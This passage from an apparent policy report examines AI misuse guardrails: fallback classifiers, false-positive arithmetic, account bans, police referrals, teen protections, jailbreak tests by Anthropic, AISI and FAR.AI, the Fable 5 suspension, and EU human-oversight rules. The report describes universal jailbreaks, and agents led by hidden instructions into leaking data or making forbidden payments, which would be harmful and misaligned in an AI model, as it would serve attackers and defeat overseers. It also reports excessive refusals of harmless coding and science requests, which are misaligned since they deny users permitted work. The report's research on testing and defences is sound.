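The burden fell unevenly, however, with almost every biology question going to the weaker model at first. Anthropic defended this by saying the alternative was to delay Fable for everyone by weeks or months. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic gave only a general assurance that the new classifier would still catch harmful requests, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change reduced safety, if at all.

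Anthropic's cybersecurity guardrails changed in a similar way. The classifier Anthropic added in June flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic began allowing searches for software flaws and expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool. It still restricted writing exploits. If the tester from the example used Fable 5.1, the model could look for the flaw in the login software, but the request for a program to break in would go to an Opus model.

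On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. According to paddo, the 5.1-point gap arose because cyber safeguards still intervened on tasks unrelated to hacking. In Anthropic's own attack tests, paddo also notes, every successful attack ran on the weaker fallback model. A fallback therefore protects people only if the weaker model's abilities are safe for an attacker to have.

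### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. For example, if a service receives 10 million requests a day and 100 are harmful, a classifier that blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones would block 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Only about 0.2% of the blocked requests would be harmful.

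| | False positive rate of 0.5% | False positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 99 | 99 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 50,000 | About 5,000 |
| Flags that are right | About 1 in 500 | About 1 in 50 |
| Daily review time, at two minutes a flag | About 1,670 hours | About 170 hours |

Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate on harmless requests produces far more false flags than correct ones. Catching every harmful request would barely change the share of flags that are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

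How much false alarms matter depends on what the service does after a flag. If it only passes the request to a weaker model, it might accept 500 false alarms for each real one, because each mistake does the user little harm. Automatically banning users on the same evidence would be indefensible, because it could ban up to 50,000 innocent users a day to catch at most 99 guilty ones. Even with the better classifier, it would ban about 50 innocent users for each guilty one.

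Requiring several flags before a ban protects innocent users less than it seems to. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day collects about three false flags a month, so a "three strikes" rule would ban ordinary customers. False flags are also not spread randomly across users. A security professional or a toxicologist triggers the classifier repeatedly for the same innocent reason, and would be among the first to lose an account.

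Having a person review every flag is also impractical. At two minutes each, the 50,000 flags would occupy more than 200 reviewers for eight hours a day, and nearly all the flagged requests would be harmless. Reviewers need a smaller set of flags in which misuse is more common. Suppose the developer could use other evidence to narrow the search to 100,000 requests that still include all 100 harmful ones. The same classifier would then flag 99 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so about one flag in six would be correct.

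### Reviewing an account over time

An account's history can supply that other evidence. The developer stores requests and answers, and automated systems search them for patterns and flag these for a person to examine. A single question about login software means little, but it is much more suspicious if a user opens an account and, starting the next day, asks the same question about forty unrelated companies within a week.

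Usage history also reveals misuse that no single request would. A thief can split an attack into small tasks that each look like ordinary programming, and spread them over several accounts. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, this is why it is not enough to analyse each exchange separately and then discard it. Sudden changes in an account's behaviour can also mean that someone has stolen a customer's login details.

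For these reasons, Anthropic began in June 2026 to keep all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. An attacker could still spread the work over a longer period or divide it between two developers' models, so that no single developer would have a record of the whole pattern.

Anthropic also made an exception because banks and other regulated firms objected to the stored records. From September, eligible customers could use Fable with no records retained until the company finished a replacement system, which was still not generally available when Anthropic updated its rules for vetted users that autumn. By the company's own reasoning, it is less able to detect slow or divided attacks through those customers' accounts in the meantime. The risk is lower because the customers are large, known organisations, but criminals also have more reason to steal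 their logins.

### Warnings, suspensions and bans

Once a developer has good evidence of misuse, it can act against the account instead of the individual request. Companies usually escalate their penalties gradually. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* describes OpenAI's steps for people who seek child sexual abuse material. ChatGPT may warn them, the company may suspend them temporarily, and repeated violations may lead to a permanent ban. A warning does little harm if the flag was a mistake, so starting with one reserves the most severe penalty for cases with more evidence.

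Users need a way to recover accounts that a company bans by mistake. Anthropic has an appeal form, and in July 2026 it added an identity check to its privacy policy. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* explains that owners of accounts flagged for possible fraud may get the chance to prove who they are before the company suspends the account. This helps real customers whose behaviour looked automated. It doesn't help users banned by mistake for reasons unrelated to identity, such as a toxicologist whose identity was never in doubt.

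Bans also fail against people who can open another account. Anthropic reports that companies trying to copy its models often use thousands of fake accounts at once. Identity checks make it harder to return, since a banned person needs someone else's documents, but they help less if the developer checks only a few users. A ban also stops the developer from seeing what the user does next. A determined attacker may move to another company's service or to an open-weight model, where nobody keeps a record.

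### Referral to the police

In the most serious cases, a developer may pass a user's conversations to the police. OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of the year. It gave no breakdown of the figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), and no baseline to compare it with, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The number could reflect careful selection or a system that misses most threats. To tell which, readers would need to know how many accounts OpenAI considered and how many referrals led police to a real danger. OpenAI plans to begin publishing a Community Safety Report in early 2027, which could include some of this information.

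According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to police within six weeks. In one, a user in San Francisco had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa objects that Anthropic made both reports voluntarily and has published no threshold for doing so.

The missing threshold matters because a mistaken referral to the police can do far more harm than a mistaken ban. Police may arrive at the home of a novelist who was writing a murder scene, or of someone who was venting anger they would never act on. People with violent thoughts may also stop talking about them to anyone, including a chatbot, if they expect a police visit. But a developer that never reports anything may hold the only warning of an attack. Publishing the threshold would somewhat help people who want to stay just under it, although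 an attacker can already avoid attention by saying less. Publishing the threshold would also let users and courts judge whether the company applies its rule consistently.

### Protecting minors and people in crisis

Most of the layers described so far protect other people from the user. Protecting users themselves requires different signals and responses. The company safety policies that METR compared offer little guidance on this. They deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and METR's list of the threats they cover does not include self-harm.

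OpenAI's October announcement included several measures that tailor ChatGPT's answers to the user. The model is to be more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence. The company is also working to apply the stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without any sign of violent intent. Constantin (2026) notes in *ChatGPT teen safety* that under-18s will get less practical information about weapons. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* that the limits apply even if a question "appears harmless". This safety margin covers a group of people instead of a topic, so a teenager with a school project on the First World War may get less detail because of limits meant to keep another teenager from getting help with a weapon.

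ChatGPT is supposed to give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them, regardless of the user's age or reason for asking, even if the information is available elsewhere online. The rule therefore doesn't depend on guessing a user's age correctly, but it also means that historians and journalists get less detail.

Guardrails can also involve parents. In July 2026, OpenAI said it would notify parents with linked accounts when their teenager had broken its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). A notified parent knows the child and can act outside the chat. But parents receive no notice if the teenager never linked an account, and a notice could make things worse in a home where the parent is the source of the danger.

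*OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations with people who seem fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. Ending a chat stops the model from reinforcing the fixation, but it may also leave a distressed person alone at a bad moment. OpenAI says it is working on these interventions with experts in mental health and violence prevention. The wording of the message that ends the chat may matter as much as how accurately the system detects fixation.

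Someone at risk of suicide presents a harder problem than someone asking for an exploit. Switching to a weaker model does not protect them, because the danger comes from how the model responds to the person and very little from its technical skill. The safer response is probably to keep talking, avoid harmful detail and direct the person to human help. The death of the 16-year-old in April 2025 showed that judging each message separately is not enough.

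### How duties divide between developer and deployer

When a deployer builds a model into its own service, each company has only some of the relevant information. The developer sees the text of requests and may recognise an attack it has met on another customer's service. The deployer knows who the users are, what they came for and whether they are likely to include children. For example, the deployer of a homework app can assume that most of its users are minors, while the model's developer may see only a stream of chemistry questions.

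Developers can pass some guardrails on to the businesses that build on their models. OpenAI gives these businesses moderation tools and guidance for protecting their own users. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's guidance on child sexual abuse covers prevention, detection and ways for users to report abuse. A small business with no safety staff may not use the tools or follow the guidance, so the developer also needs its own classifiers.

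Anthropic imposes firmer conditions on access to its most dangerous capabilities. By default, approval for vetted access covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Mythos for clients must apply again for each service. Usually, the firm's staff operate the model and review the results, and clients never write prompts or see raw output. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model. Without these conditions, a vetted firm could resell access to a model with loosened safeguards to unvetted customers.

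### The privacy cost

The layers that identify users and track their behaviour work better when a company knows more about those users. Someone who wants vetted access may have to submit a passport and a picture of their face. Anthropic says that Persona holds these images, that Anthropic can view them when necessary but keeps no copies, and that neither company uses them to train Anthropic's models. TechRadar reported that when the checks began, some users still worried that the data would be used for other purposes. Limiting how the images are used also doesn't protect them from theft, and people cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password.

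Stored conversations may reveal even more, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and employers' secrets. Anthropic limits the harm by deleting its 30-day records on schedule in almost all cases and logging every time an employee looks at them. A false positive can still invade an innocent person's privacy, because a stranger may read their conversation to check the flag. In the illustrative service above, this could happen tens of thousands of times a day if people reviewed every flag.

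Anthropic's replacement system is designed to let the company keep monitoring for misuse without holding the data. Business customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the records for serious misuse and send flags to the customer's staff, who may already have clearance to read privileged or confidential material. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026, according to The Stack.

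This arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee or a stolen login. It is much weaker if the people responsible for the misuse also run the review, since no Anthropic employee has to look at the flag. Not every customer can get the same privacy, because a large company can negotiate over who reads its conversations, while an individual subscriber mostly has to accept the developer's terms.

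## How well user guardrails resist misuse

Developers test guardrails by inviting people to break them. The testers mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats the safeguards for most harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. A jailbreak that works for only one question is usually less dangerous, because someone trying to build a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong.

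Skilled testers now need hours or days to defeat the best guardrails, up from minutes. But only some companies have this level of protection, and mainly for the few subjects in which they have invested.

### Anthropic's classifier studies

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early large test in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of work, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

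That prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers trained a more practical version. In tests, the model refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts with this version, compared with 14% without it. The practical version raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks targeted the stricter prototype, so they are only weak evidence that the practical version resists jailbreaks.

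*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found 13 high-risk jailbreaks against a system of the older type. Each jailbreak worked on more than five of eight weapons questions, meaning it got answers at least half as complete as an unguarded model's. Four worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find.

The older system judged requests and answers separately. Its successor reads each answer together with the request, which makes harmful exchanges harder to disguise but initially increased compute use by half. The researchers then added a lighter check that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, this first check is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity and uses almost no extra compute.

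| Classifier system | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Reads request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Adds a cheap first check | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the best supported of these results. The evidence for greater resistance is weaker because it rests on very few jailbreaks. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in the final version, in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, and would have found three or four at the older system's rate. If such discoveries occur at random, a system no better than the old one would still have about a 12% chance of doing this well.

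The result also depends on who tests the guardrails. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on every question, for the version in the table's third row. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some, but they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

A low average refusal rate can hide frequent refusals for particular users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports how Fable 5's broad safeguards affected its scores on tests by the firm Vals AI. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on graduate-level science questions when a weaker model answered the ones it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The safeguards must therefore have intervened on more than a third of the questions. But counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall result on the firm's tests only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

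Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse, which is a drawback for the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried them because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

### What outside testers found

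Guardrails are weaker on subjects where developers have focused less effort. In a 2025 public competition, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded (Zou, Lin and colleagues, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025).

Only about one attempt in thirty succeeded, but an attacker can keep trying, and most of the agents broke most of the rules within 100 attempts. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Some attacks were instructions hidden in material the agent read while working. The user can be the victim of such an attack, so checking the user's identity or history does not help.

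The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government described this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team attributed such gains to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models. On one model, the team needed about five hours to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to defeat those against other harmful requests. A company that reported only the five-hour figure would overstate how well the model resists misuse overall.

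Testers could still break cybersecurity safeguards in 2026. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

The security vendor Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's hacking ability. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

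Outsiders would probably need longer than AISI. In earlier tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and access to its safety monitor's reasoning. But automation reduces the labour. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

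*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, instead estimates how much money an attacker would need to jailbreak a model. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one that worked in every field cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that an attacker using its tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

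GPT-5.6 did well in this test even though AISI had repeatedly broken it before launch. The results are compatible because OpenAI had blocked the attacks that AISI reported, and FAR.AI's main figures assume a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI warns that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. The $14,000 figure is therefore useful for comparing models but is not what a specialist would have to spend.

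OpenAI reports further progress with GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also made fewer unnecessary refusals, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), so the gain did not come simply from refusing more requests of every kind. These are OpenAI's own tests, and attackers will look for prompts the tests don't cover.

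### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Before the launch, government bodies, private firms and Anthropic staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

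Two days after Fable 5's release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned US officials that its researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials about the model.

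A source at Anthropic told Axios that on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without giving details of the threat. Anthropic did not withdraw them, and that evening the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

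Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

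Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", as quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. These promises may matter more than the new classifier, because the 99% figure covers only one technique and attackers can develop others.

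### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic considered the finding minor. In its tests, several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic believed the researchers had only reached Fable's safety margin, which consists of requests that are probably harmless.

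Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

Officials saw a threat to national security. One told Axios that the government was not worried about other models because none exceeded the capability level Mythos had set. On this view, a gap in the most capable model's safeguards is serious even if the first outputs it allows are not. Another source blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked for this and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused.

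A further reason may have been that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the jailbreak, according to a report by the news outlet Semafor that Nolan cites. Semafor could not establish what evidence supported this suspicion, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised it. Later in June, the think tank CNAS (2026) still described the jailbreak's exact severity as contested.

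Anthropic has the stronger case about what Amazon's researchers obtained, since it named weaker models that could produce the same results. But those comparisons cannot rule out that a bypass that gets a model to find simple flaws might also get it to find difficult ones that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability, and the government has published no evidence that it did. Officials had to decide within a day whether to accept the company's judgement of its own product.

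Anthropic's decision in September to let Fable 5.1 search for flaws fits its view that such searches are mostly defensive.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. The same problem soon affected another company, as the US government also restricted access to GPT-5.6, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. When Fable returned, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

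- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different attack tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Anthropic published an early draft of the full scoring system soon afterwards. Assessors score a jailbreak on each criterion and add up the results to place it on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the final level if the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

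Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero on capability gain today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

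If Anthropic is right about the Amazon report, that jailbreak would also score zero, and the assessment would end before anyone considered how broadly the technique worked. The draft partly deals with this by letting assessors raise the level at their discretion. But it doesn't require the assessors to be independent of the developer, which has an interest in a low score.

The comparison with existing tools also has the same weakness as marginal risk. A jailbreak scores lower once other models can do the same dangerous thing, even though the total danger may be growing. The scale is therefore better for deciding which jailbreak to fix first than whether a model is safe enough to sell.

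A jailbreak can only be scored if someone reports it. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises it for accepting reports from anyone and allowing researchers to publish their findings after coordinating with the company. But the programme doesn't pay researchers or cover biological or chemical weapons. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, so a researcher who finds one may have nowhere to report it.

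### Open-weight models and resold access

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to stop refusing. AISI calls such models "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse", according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

Developers can still filter the training data. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test only from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so general progress added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed. One likely reason for the small drop is that a model can work out much of hacking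 from ordinary programming knowledge.

Results in biology are more encouraging. In October 2026 AISI found that filtering was effective for open-weight protein models, without much loss of other abilities. But it warned that the protection may not survive further training, which anyone with the weights can attempt.

Open-weight models also limit how long guardrails on closed models can keep a capability from attackers. In summer 2026, AISI found that two recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Even a perfect guardrail on a closed model would therefore keep a given level of hacking ability from attackers for only about half a year, unless open-weight developers also withheld it.

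Some attackers get access to closed models through other people's accounts. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Resale undermines identity checks because the developer has checked only the original customer. The developer's classifiers still apply to the buyer's requests, unless the resold account has looser safeguards.

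The centre also found that the attacks were of a familiar kind, though faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. For this sort of misuse, protecting the targets better may help more than improving the guardrails further.

### Failures to protect users

The tests described so far assume that the user is trying to defeat the guardrails, so they reveal little about users who need protection from the model. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harms to such users on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed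 to discourage suicide and violence.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. The claims against the company are allegations, and the courts have yet to decide how far it was responsible.

OpenAI's reply is hard to assess, because there is no widely used measure of protection for vulnerable users comparable to hours to jailbreak or cost per jailbreak. A long conversation with a distressed teenager can go wrong without a jailbreak. OpenAI says that Astra applies its limits for under-18s more consistently than the previous model and responds more safely when the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request. Its summary gives no figures for either improvement. A useful test would follow simulated users through weeks of conversation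 and record how often the model made their condition worse.

### Whether delay is worth having

Since testers keep finding jailbreaks, critics can argue that guardrails only delay misuse. Anthropic partly agrees. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks and expects someone to find universal ones eventually. It wants only narrow jailbreaks to be easy to find, universal ones to require extensive resources, and monitoring to catch the attacks that succeed.

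Monitoring makes the delay caused by guardrails more useful. Testers needed about 198,000 attempts to find one high-risk jailbreak in Anthropic's final classifier. An attacker who made a similar number of attempts on a live service would risk repeated account bans and might attract police attention. People acting on impulse or without technical skill will often give up well before that.

But once a specialist publishes a working jailbreak, a novice can copy it for free until the developer blocks it. How well the cost of finding a jailbreak deters misuse therefore depends on how quickly the developer learns of the technique and responds. An expected cost of $14,000 would also do little to discourage a state or a successful ransomware gang.

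The greatest weakness is that an attacker refused by Fable 5 can turn to a model that costs $58 to break. FAR.AI concludes that security depends heavily on the weakest frontier model an attacker can access. It adds that every weakness it found has a defence already in use at another company, so companies could make the weakest models much more expensive to break without new research.

Guardrails on a single model still matter when that model can do something no other available model can, because defenders can use the delay to fix the flaws that the model would expose. This is why vetted security teams get Mythos while the public gets Fable. The delay is useful only if those teams find and fix the flaws before open-weight models become as capable. Nobody knows how much misuse guardrails have prevented, because there is no good count of the attackers who gave up.

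Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Its guardrails were among the best in outside tests, where Fable 5 was one of the two models that FAR.AI could not break, but the company does not consider them good enough for a more capable model. Models already on sale remain available and still rely on the existing filters.

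## How people review, override and stop an AI system

When a harmful request gets past the guardrails, or an agent goes wrong without a harmful request, a person may still be able to intervene. That person has to see what the system is doing, recognise the problem and have a way to act on it in time.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most detailed legal description of these conditions. It will not apply to most coding agents, but its list of what an overseer must be able to do can still serve as a checklist for them.

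### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five abilities for people who oversee an AI system, such as a recruiter overseeing software that ranks job applicants. The provider must supply the system in a form that gives overseers these abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

The recruiter must be able to understand what the software can and cannot do, and to watch for faults. If its maker tested it mostly on people with unbroken careers, the recruiter needs to know this before trusting its ranking of someone who spent five years raising children. The recruiter also needs to know how the software normally performs, because someone who doesn't know the usual share of women on the shortlist would not notice a sudden fall.

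Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This requirement is weak because a recruiter can know about the bias and still approve nearly everything. *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026), a draft European standard meant to support Article 14, has one section on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. A provider could test for it by inserting wrong rankings and counting how many the recruiters accept. The draft was open for comment until October 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body.

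The recruiter must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 might only mean that an applicant resembles people the firm hired before. A recruiter who reads it as an 80% chance that the applicant will do the job well will give it too much weight.

Next, the recruiter must be free to disregard, override or reverse the output. They can disregard the ranking by deciding without it, override it by moving a low-ranked applicant onto the shortlist, or reverse it by withdrawing a rejection that the software has already sent. A reversal can come too late if the applicant has already taken another job.

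Overseers can override only the outputs they see. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring process in which software extracts information from CVs, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist before a recruiter makes the final decision. A recruiter who opens only the shortlist can't override the ranking of a good applicant whom the software placed 200th, because the recruiter never sees that applicant.

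Finally, the overseer must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. This is easy with ranking software, because the recruiters can go back to reading CVs themselves, but much harder with an agent that is halfway through changing a database.

A stop button alone does not give the overseer the guidance described in a recital of the Act. The recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that a system should, where appropriate, guide the overseer on whether, when and how to intervene.

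### What the provider builds and the deployer supplies

Article 14 is mainly about design. Before selling a system, the provider must identify the oversight measures the system needs. The provider then builds them in where technically feasible, leaves them for the deployer to carry out, or does some of each. For example, the maker of the hiring software might build a screen for restoring rejected applicants and instruct customers to have a recruiter read a sample of the rejections every week.

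The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

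Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers must both understand when to act and have the control to do so. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to prevent it. A well-trained recruiter is in that position if they can't change a ranking, or if they can but must check 400 rankings an hour.

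*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) uses a longer list of conditions from earlier research. An effective overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (they can't be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job well. Article 26 covers the first two fairly directly by requiring authority, competence and training. It addresses tiredness and boredom only if the "support" it requires includes reasonable hours and varied work. It leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum number of overseers or time per decision.

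Authority is probably the easiest of these to fake. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that companies tend to point to an organisation chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. The chart shows who has the job, but not whether that person may stop the system without asking a manager. Overseers who must justify every unnecessary stop, but never an error they let through, will learn not to intervene. A deployer could prevent this by stating in writing which systems each overseer may stop, who takes over at night, and that nobody will be punished for stopping a system in good faith.

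The arrangement is weaker when the provider uses another company's model. A company that builds hiring software on another firm's general-purpose model must still comply with Article 14, but Punzi and colleagues point out that it may lack technical information that only the model's developer has. The deployer then can't train recruiters to watch for weaknesses it hasn't been told about.

### When two people must confirm a result

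Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people, is the only use for which Article 14 requires people to approve an output before anyone acts on it. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. They may belong to different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system.

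The word "separately" matters because two reviewers protect much better when their errors are independent. The second check adds very little if the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict and usually agrees with it. Even reviewers who never confer may make the same mistake about a blurred photograph. DIN's draft includes measures to keep the reviewers independent and technical measures to block unreviewed matches.

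The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the second check is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception may remove the check where people need it most, because a wrong match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

No law described here requires two approvals for an agent's actions, but a deployer could require them for the few actions that would do the most damage, such as deleting a company's main database. Many businesses already require two signatures for large payments.

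### Approving, monitoring and reviewing afterwards

People can oversee an agent by approving each action in advance, by monitoring it and stepping in when something looks wrong, or by reviewing a sample of its actions afterwards. Article 14 requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but does not specify which of these forms to use.

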